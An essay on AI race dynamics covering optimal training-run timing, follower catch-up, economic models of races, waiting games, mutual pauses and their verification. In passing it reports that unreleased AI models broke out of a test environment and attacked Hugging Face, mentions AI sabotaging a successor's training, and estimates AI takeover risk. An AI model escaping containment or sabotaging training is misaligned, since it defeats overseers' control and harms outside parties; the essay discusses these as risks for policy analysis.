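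Space travel is a purer case of lock-in, since a crew cannot change engines on the way. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, describes an example from Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006), a journey of six light years to Barnard's Star. At 150 kilometres a second the trip would take 12,000 years, and a faster ship that left later would pass any ship that left now. If the achievable speed doubles every century, a crew that waits 690 years can make the trip in 100 years and arrive 790 years from now.

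Kennedy called the temptation to keep waiting an incentive trap, and showed that waiting helps only up to a point. According to the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the journey would take 145 years. Crews that leave before or after that date arrive later. The astronomers' rule gives almost the same journey time: a century divided by ln 2, or 144 years.

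### Whether AI developers are locked in

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the same reasoning to AI. They fixed the finishing date and asked which starting date would give a developer the most computation for its money. If only hardware improves, no training run should last longer than about 3.6 years. Better algorithms lower the limit to 1.2 years, and growing budgets lower it to six and a half months.

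These limits depend on what a developer can change during a run. It can buy and add chips, so it has no need to wait for a bigger budget. The training method is harder to change, so a developer that starts early is locked into old algorithms more than old chips. If budgets grow, algorithms improve and developers can add chips, the limit is about ten months.

A 2025 update by Epoch AI put the limit on the length of a training run at 8.6 months when improvements in both hardware and algorithms are counted. Epoch AI expected the longest frontier runs to reach that limit around May 2027. Runs shorter than the limit finish in the order they start, so a follower cannot overtake a leader's run by starting later.

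The limit would be only 4.6 months if algorithms and data are improving as fast as some newer estimates suggest. Delaying a seven-month run would then make it finish earlier, but only by about two weeks, which is little help to a follower half a year behind.

Developers do not seem to time their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* examined 95 past runs, the longest of which took six months. On average, the runs used chips released two and a half years earlier, which roughly doubled the cost of the computation compared with the best chips available. New chips appear only every year or two, so a delay of a few months usually brings no better hardware. Developers can also reuse their chips after a run, which makes buying early less wasteful than the theory implies. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that OpenAI had changed hardware partway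 through training GPT-4.

A leading AI company is much more like the team that keeps upgrading than like a starship, because it trains one model for some months, then starts the next with newer chips and methods.

### What waiting saves

A follower that finishes later may still gain by waiting, because it pays less. In the astronomers' example, a job takes five years on today's machine, and an equally fast machine costs 43% as much after 1.8 years. A team that waited 1.8 years to buy the cheaper machine would finish 6.8 years from now. A team that waited five years would pay about a tenth of today's price and finish ten years from now.

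*Computational Asteroseismology* (2001) describes the same situation for a group of astronomers who did not wait. They built a specialised parallel computer to study the interiors of stars. Soon afterwards, they calculated that 16 newer processors would match the machine in less space and for less money, but by then they had used the original for their research.

Costs fall much faster in AI because methods and data improve along with chips. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI guesses that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the yearly fall between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold. MIRI got the lower figure by taking the median and the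 higher one by weighting some levels of ability more than others.

The price of computation also falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. Under Epoch AI's central guess, a follower that trains an equally good model six months after the leader pays about 27% as much for the final run, or between 12% and 61% across the interval. Meta, which waited longer, matched GPT-3 for about a seventh of the estimated cost of OpenAI's final run.

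Epoch AI thinks much of these savings may come from better training data, including text written by stronger models. In an early case of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher", the small model kept 97% of the teacher's abilities with 3% of the computation. Waiting saves a follower money this way only if someone has already paid to train the teacher.

A small developer may also gain less than these averages suggest. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, replacing an older kind of neural network with a transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 6 at a small scale and by a factor of 26 at a scale thirty times larger.

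A follower that waits can get an existing ability for less money, but the leader can use the cheaper methods too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer do more with the same budget. By the time a developer with a moderate budget can afford an ability, the largest investor has usually reached a more advanced one, so waiting is a poor way to take the lead.

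Someone who only wants to use AI may find last year's models good enough. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given level on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Users have often had to pay more for the newest levels of performance, because much of the recent progress came from models that cost more to run.

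### Races and waiting games

If companies lose little by waiting, none may want to lead. Dasgupta (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, considered both races, in which each company wants to be first, and waiting games, in which each would rather another company went first so that it could imitate the result.

How long a lead lasts can decide whether companies want to go first or wait. Suppose a new product costs $100 million to develop and $65 million to copy, the average ratio that Mansfield found. The pioneer earns $5 million a month while it is alone in the market, and the two companies earn the same amount once the copy appears. Going first costs an extra $35 million, which takes seven months to earn back. If copying takes longer than that, both companies want to be first. If it takes less, each prefers to be second, although both would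 rather go first than have no product.

Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) summarises the economist Heidrun Hoppe's 2000 finding that a race can turn into a waiting game when a new technology becomes less likely to be profitable. The company that waits learns from its rival's experience without paying for a failure. Reasoning models fit this pattern to some extent, since OpenAI took the risk with o1 and its rivals could then invest with more confidence.

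The strongest company does not always go first. As *Blocking entry in a timing game* explains, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1987 that an industry's leader may prefer to let a rival innovate and then benefit from the rival's work. Google was slow to build large language models before GPT-3, but apparently because of an oversight rather than a strategy of this kind.

AI companies are racing today, even though a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks. They must think that leading for a few weeks is very valuable, or doubt that they could catch up quickly if they fell behind. Followers still wait for some things. A Chinese developer may wait for the price of training data to drop before buying it, or for an American company to find out which method works, while it works on everything else.

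### When both sides stop and compute keeps growing

A pause in AI development could also make waiting valuable to the follower. If the leader and the follower both stop improving their models but keep installing chips, the capability gap stays the same. The follower would then need less time to close that gap, because it would have more chips to work with.

Gan calculates how this time changes, assuming each country's compute doubles every six months. The table gives the catch-up time if the follower breaks the pause and the leader does not respond. It compares Gan's fitted follower, which borrows most of its progress, with one that has as much compute as the leader and borrows nothing. Both followers start six months behind. The last column shows how long the leader would need, after restarting at full speed, to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses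 human experts in every field.

| Length of the pause so far | Fitted follower catches up in | Follower with equal compute catches up in | Restarted leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 4.4 months | 18.0 months |
| One year | 8.6 months | 2.4 months | 11.2 months |
| Two years | 5.7 months | 1.2 months | 6.5 months |

Compute quadruples every year, which by Gan's square-root rule doubles research speed. A follower that breaks the pause after one year therefore does its own research twice as fast as it would have at the start, and one that breaks it after two years does so four times as fast.

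The fitted follower's catch-up time falls more slowly than that because its borrowing depends on the gap, so extra chips do not speed it up. In the invented example, the simple formula gives similar times: 12.1 months at the start, 8.2 after one year and 5.2 after two.

With no pause, the follower with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months because it has more chips than the leader had at the same level. All of its progress speeds up as compute grows, so each year of the pause cuts its catch-up time almost in half.

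Waiting does not help the follower catch up with the leader any earlier. In the fitted model, a follower that breaks the pause on the first day catches up in month 12. If it waits a year, it catches up between months 20 and 21, and if it waits two years, shortly before month 30. A research programme can use new chips as they arrive, so starting earlier always means catching up earlier. Waiting does shorten the time between breaking the pause and catching up, which gives the leader less time to notice and respond.

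The leader also accumulates chips while it pauses. After two years, it has 16 times as much compute and does research four times as fast at the same level of capability. It then needs 6.5 months for a climb that would have taken 18, so the two-year pause delays the end of the climb by only about 12.5 months.

This does not restore the leader's old lead, measured in months, because the follower speeds up too. After a two-year pause, Gan's independent follower, which has half the leader's compute, could close its six-month gap in 1.7 months. As in Kokotajlo's corrected argument, the same lead in capability amounts to fewer months when everybody moves faster.

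### If compute stops growing

All of these numbers depend on compute continuing to double every six months during the pause. Gan assumes this and acknowledges that a pause could change how much companies invest. Companies buy chips partly to train larger models, and investors pay for many of them because they expect AI to improve. One reader of Centauri Dreams made the same objection to Kennedy's argument, saying that if everyone put off buying computers until faster ones came out, sales would collapse and nobody would develop the faster ones.

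The supply of AI chips would probably not stop growing as soon as a pause began, because companies would still need chips to serve customers and have already ordered many of them. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, had doubled in one quarter. That figure covers one supplier's shipments rather than the world's stock of chips, but it shows how quickly supply was growing before any pause.

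If compute doubled only once a year, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of 10.1 months after a one-year pause and 8.2 months after a two-year pause. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay at 12.1 months. Slower growth would also reduce the restarted leader's extra speed in the same proportion, so a pause would be safer for the leader but would lose it more time. In the longer run, physical limits also have to slow growth. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the astronomers' calculation, cautions that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

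The follower's chips might also grow more slowly than the leader's. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time at the start of a pause. The simple formula puts the increase at about three months after two years of pause, because the difference in chips has had longer to build up. Export controls therefore matter more the longer a pause lasts. A follower that broke the pause in secret could probably use only some of its chips.

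### What a follower forgets while it waits

The wait calculation treats a team that has been idle for two years as equal to one that has been working. The same reader of Centauri Dreams had run a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. Decades later, a $400 home computer could do it in less than two hours. Those figures favor waiting, but the reader pointed out that without writing and testing the program in 1982, "i would not have learned anything back then."

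Even moderate inexperience can cancel the benefit of waiting. In the five-year example, the team that waits finishes a year before the team that keeps its old machine. If lack of practice made the waiting team's computation take 50% longer, it would finish slightly after the other team.

AI developers have more to lose by waiting than these astronomers did. A shortage of people who could train large models was one of the main things that delayed rivals after GPT-3, and people learn to train them by doing it. Skilled staff may also leave a company that has nothing for them to do. Gan's follower, however, resumes after two years with its skills intact and four times the research speed, so 5.7 months may be too short.

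A follower can keep some of its skill by training small models while it waits for the chips to train large ones. This costs much less than competing at the frontier, and the follower would have people who know what to do when the chips arrive. But a follower can't learn everything from small models. Blue Origin, for example, took ten years to go from landing its small rocket to landing a large one.

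## What this means for racing and slowing down

Whether a competitor races, slows down or gives up depends partly on how long it expects a lead to last. A follower that thinks it can never catch up has little reason to keep spending. If the leader expects a rival to pass it next month, it has little reason to slow down. Economists developed much of this theory in the early 1980s while studying patents. In 2026, one of them and a new co-author added the possibility that the technology itself causes a disaster.

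### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a patent race stays competitive and when it turns into a monopoly. In its first model, two companies research at the same fixed speed, but one starts slightly earlier. Each company's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. A company working alone could expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

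The late starter gives up at once, however small the head start. Suppose a company facing an active rival needs about two years' experience before it can expect to profit by staying in the race. The leader reaches that point first and will never quit after that, so the follower has to. Both companies can foresee this, so the follower gives up immediately to avoid wasting money, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first.

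This result requires that leapfrogging, the paper's term for a follower overtaking the leader in experience, be impossible. Fudenberg and colleagues also allow leapfrogging in two ways. In one version, research has two stages, and a lucky follower can finish the first stage before the leader. In the other, each company learns of its rival's research only after a delay, so a follower can speed up and get ahead before the leader responds. When leapfrogging is possible, companies may compete hard while they are close, and a follower drops out only if it falls far enough behind. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny lead is again enough to end the race.

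AI developers leapfrog each other often and hide much of their work, so a lead of a few months should not make rivals give up. Rivals can also earn money without being first, unlike in a patent race, where the loser gets nothing. A much longer lead might discourage a company, but a government that wants its own AI for military reasons could keep funding it.

### Why followers may try harder

A leader may also gain less than a newcomer from the next invention. Suppose a company earns $5 million a month from its product, and a new product that would replace it would earn $10 million. The company would gain $5 million a month by inventing the new product, but a newcomer would gain the full $10 million. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) traces this replacement effect to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962. The paper contrasts it with a pre-emptive effect that Richard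 Gilbert and David Newbery described in 1982, in which an established company innovates to keep a competitor out.

Which effect is stronger depends on how certain the invention is. If a newcomer will definitely have the product tomorrow unless the established company gets it today, the old $5 million is at risk either way, so the established company has a strong reason to move first. Reinganum's *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* instead assumes that nobody knows when the discovery will come. The established company keeps earning from its old product while the search continues, and its own success would end that income sooner. It therefore invests less than the challenger and is more likely than not to lose the patent.

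Josh Lerner's 1997 study of disk drives found a similar pattern in a real industry. Manufacturers competed to store more data in the same space, and those that trailed the leader innovated more. A follower with a better drive could take customers from everyone, while the leader would mostly have kept its existing customers. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites Lerner's study and two others as evidence that companies behind in a race try to catch up.

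The replacement effect is probably weak among the top AI companies. A new model from OpenAI takes sales from OpenAI's previous one, but a rival would soon have taken many of those sales anyway. A company that expects to lead for only seven weeks cannot delay its next model and keep profiting from the current one, as it could if it expected to lead for five years.

### When a disaster would hurt every competitor

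At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. As the technology advances, it may cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good. A company that stops keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less as its rival moves ahead. The danger disappears once both have stopped. Stopping is permanent, on the assumption that rebuilding teams and infrastructure would cost too much.

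Each company compares how fast further progress raises its profits with how likely that progress is to cause a disaster. If the companies can immediately see each other stop, they never go past the point where these two rates are equal for a company whose rival is standing still. At that point, either company can stop, knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

If companies are slow to notice when a rival stops, the first to stop loses ground while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever although both would prefer to stop. In the paper's numerical example, taking its unit of time to be a year, a company's own progress raises its profits at 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. Companies discount future profits at 10% a year, and disaster arrives at a rate of 100% a year, which means a 63% chance within the first year. The companies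 can then race forever only if each takes more than 15 years, on average, to notice that the other has stopped. If the disaster rate were just above 50%, the threshold would be five years. Slow detection alone is therefore unlikely to keep two such companies racing.

Doubt about the rival is more damaging. Suppose each company thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that the other would ever stop. For the same example, the table shows what two companies would do if both were in fact willing to stop.

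| Average time to notice a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | They may stop together or race forever |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | They race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can pay, and endless racing becomes less likely as news gets faster |

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. When two companies can each soon find out whether the other has stopped, both would rather wait for proof than stop at an agreed time. Stopping first and relying on a willing rival to follow becomes the better choice only when news is faster still. Even with instant news, the only assurance in the model is that the chance of two willing companies racing forever is at most 30%.

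Much of this holds only if stopping is permanent, and OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September was plainly reversible. A company that could restart would risk less by stopping first, but its rival would have less reason to trust that it had really stopped.

### When companies can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can change their speed at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' full speed. Disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety. Two companies that advance together at the same rate as safety run no risk of disaster.

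Suppose safety advances at half the companies' full speed, and progress affects profits as in the previous example. If two equal companies race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 25% a year from its own faster progress and loses 12.5% from its rival's faster progress. Racing therefore raises each company's profits by 12.5% a year, so pacing is better for both if the yearly disaster rate is above 12.5%. A company that slows down alone gives up the whole 25%, because its rival doesn't slow down too.

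If the disaster rate is below 12.5% a year, the companies cannot sustain pacing. Between 12.5% and 25%, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 25%, a company would rather slow down even if its rival always raced, so racing cannot continue indefinitely. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 5%, because a company would give up much less by slowing down.

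In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both companies at a slower pace, with each racing only once it sees the other do so. But if the companies see only each other's released models, one can race in secret until it releases new ones. By the time its rival responds, the first company has a lead that the response cannot undo.

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the invented figures, with future profits discounted at 30% a year. It gives the longest delay between internal progress and release at which pacing can survive.

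| Disaster rate while AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 12.5% a year | None |
| 13% a year | 2.8 months |
| 15% a year | 14 months |
| 20% a year | 4.5 years |
| 25% a year or more | Any delay |

OpenAI waited seven months between training GPT-4 and releasing it. A delay that long would break the agreement at a disaster rate of 13% but not at 15%. Companies could shorten the delay by letting independent evaluators report on their internal models before release.

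The model assumes that an AI system earns money and creates danger only after release. But the danger can start earlier. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If secret development is itself dangerous, a company that cheats faces the risk sooner and so has less reason to cheat.

Neither of these models includes diffusion, the spread of knowledge from a leader to its rivals. In both, a company that gets ahead in secret stays ahead until its rival develops faster. If the rival could copy what the company had gained, the company would benefit less from cheating. Companies that expect leads to last should therefore find it harder to agree on a slowdown than companies that expect rivals to copy their gains.

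### Slowing down alone

A country that cannot get an agreement can still use some of its lead to slow down. Besides a temporary ban on improving models, the AI Futures Project proposes three ways for the American government to slow its own developers.

The government could regulate how companies use their compute. In the group's example, at least 70% would serve outside customers and 25% would go to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. Regulators then wouldn't have to decide which research is really about safety, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors.

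Alternatively, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would often get a new model before its developer could use it for that research. The rule would also delay when an AI system could sabotage its successor's training.

The group would prefer a limit on risk, if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that chance. Companies could then move faster if they became safer. But the estimates would be partly subjective, so companies could lobby the assessors, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

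In the group's worked example, going at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The limit would reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the group says, each could run an average risk of roughly 1% a month. At that rate, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, each company's average would have to be nearer 0.6% a month.

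The group expects the United States to gain at most about a year by acting alone, but still favours starting at home, partly because tested rules and experienced auditors would help with a later agreement.

Gan simulates versions of these policies with a follower that keeps racing. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe from either country. In the first column of results, whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. In the second, both continue until they finish.

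| What the leader does | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses the freed compute for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses all its compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
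| Limits its risk each month | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies would help if the leader had no rival. They reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68% and 65%, respectively. But with a rival racing, they raise the total chance of a catastrophe. Both slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower can catch up when mistakes are most dangerous. The follower has also learned less about safety than the leader.

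The AI Futures Project has a good reason for wanting to slow down late, since more capable AI could do more of the safety work. Gan's result is a strong objection to slowing down late while a rival races close behind, but not if the rival slows down too. The group also says it would loosen the limit if China sped up.

The percentages depend on two assumptions, a 75% risk and a follower that learns about safety half as fast as the leader, so comparing them is more useful than relying on the exact values. The results for the two 12-month pauses differ by 42 percentage points only because the leader uses its freed compute differently in each. The temporary ban, the simplest of the AI Futures Project's options, would send all of that compute to customers.

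### What a mutual pause needs

If both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, Gan estimates the risk at 27%, barely below the 29% if only the leader pauses. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk to 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but only to 79% if both countries continue until they finish.

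Each country would still be tempted to cheat on the pause. To stay ahead, the leader must detect a secret programme and restart its own before the follower catches up. The time it has to do this shrinks as both sides accumulate chips, so inspectors who need ten months to discover cheating are fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

Gan also calculates how likely detection must be to make cheating on a pause unattractive. In the example, a country gets 2.5 units of value if the pause holds, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the other country catches it and both race. If its chance of getting caught in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This falls to 2.5 when q is about 32%, so inspectors can make cheating unattractive without catching most attempts. But a government that misjudges the odds or values winning more than Gan assumes might still cheat, and at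 that detection rate 68% of attempts would succeed.

As the time to respond shrinks, the countries must pay for more inspection to keep the same chance of catching a cheat. In the example, they stop being willing to pay after about 19 months. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. A two-month delay in restarting development would cut the 19 months to 11. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, no agreement would be possible unless inspection became cheaper. Gan chose the values of winning, survival and inspection without evidence, so these figures are not forecasts.

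Greater danger can make an agreement harder to keep. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a country that discovered cheating might prefer to let its rival win than to start racing again. Its threat to restart would then not deter cheating. With the 80% risk from the simulations, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, greater danger encourages restraint, because a company that fears disaster enough slows down for its own sake.

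### Pausing from behind

A follower may have more reason to slow down than the leader does, although under most proposals the leader would slow down first. A follower that is going to lose anyway may prefer to lose to a leader that has time to be careful.

Suppose a follower values its own victory at 100, the leader's at 30 and a disaster at zero. If both race, there is a 40% chance of disaster. If the follower pauses and the leader uses the time to make its AI safer, the chance falls to 20%. A follower with no hope of winning gets 18 on average by racing and 24 by pausing. Pausing is still better if the follower has some chance of winning, as long as that chance is below one in seven when the race avoids disaster.

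The follower will pause only if it also thinks that second place is worth little and that the leader will respond by slowing down. The leader must be able to verify the pause and to speed up again in time if the follower resumes. If the leader uses the pause only to get further ahead, the danger may not fall.

Few AI developers are likely to think their chances are that poor. Among American companies, followers have often overtaken leaders, and a Chinese government that expects its own chips to improve could reasonably hope to win later. A leader could try to remove that hope by racing further ahead, but this would increase the danger the pause is supposed to reduce. Restricting the follower's chips would be a safer way to lower its hopes, but it might also make the follower less willing to trust the leader with victory.

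### What a leader would do with a year

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks people who want the United States to race what happens after it wins. In Gwern's example, the United States builds artificial general intelligence a year before China. China then knows that it can be done, learns or steals much of the method, and starts a crash programme.

The United States could use a one-year lead to sabotage Chinese AI by hacking, or to seek international approval to bomb Chinese facilities. It could also share or license the technology to China, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern asks supporters of a race to choose a plan and explain why a real government would carry it out. After 1945, the United States had a nuclear monopoly but no agreed way to keep it. Destroying the Soviet programme by force might have worked, but the government was never going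 to do it. Gwern also rejects asking the new AI systems what to do, because they might only suggest something the government had already refused to do.

One answer to Gwern's challenge is that the lead would grow until nobody could close it, as in RAND's economic model. The challenge is hardest to answer for people who expect AI to keep spreading as quickly as it has so far, because on their view the winner would have only a few months to act.

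The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues more modestly that a longer lead would give the United States time to prepare for dangerous abilities before its rivals had them. Even if China eventually catches up, the United States could first use advanced AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software, rewrite old code in safer programming languages, and improve screening of DNA orders and surveillance for new diseases.

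Such preparation can take longer than the lead lasts. The institute expected a model as capable as Claude Mythos to be widely available to Chinese organisations by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to strengthen its cybersecurity. On one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview even sooner. Defences against biological attacks take longer to build because they need factories, equipment and changes to buildings as well as better software.

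The institute also thinks a longer lead would make it easier to justify moving compute from automated AI research to safety, and would strengthen the American position in negotiations. It puts the present lead at about eight months. An American industry estimate suggests that stopping distillation might add seven more, and tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would add several. The institute thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case, but the chip controls would have to add at least nine months for that to happen. The seven months for distillation look high, since ChinaTalk estimates that China would fall only about seven months further behind if it could borrow nothing at all from the United States.

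These uses of a lead compete with each other. The United States can repair software while its companies continue at full speed, and still have the lead afterwards. If the companies slow down to do safety research, they use up some of the lead. The United States could also offer to slow down in negotiations, but the offer would be worth less to China if the companies were already slowing down.
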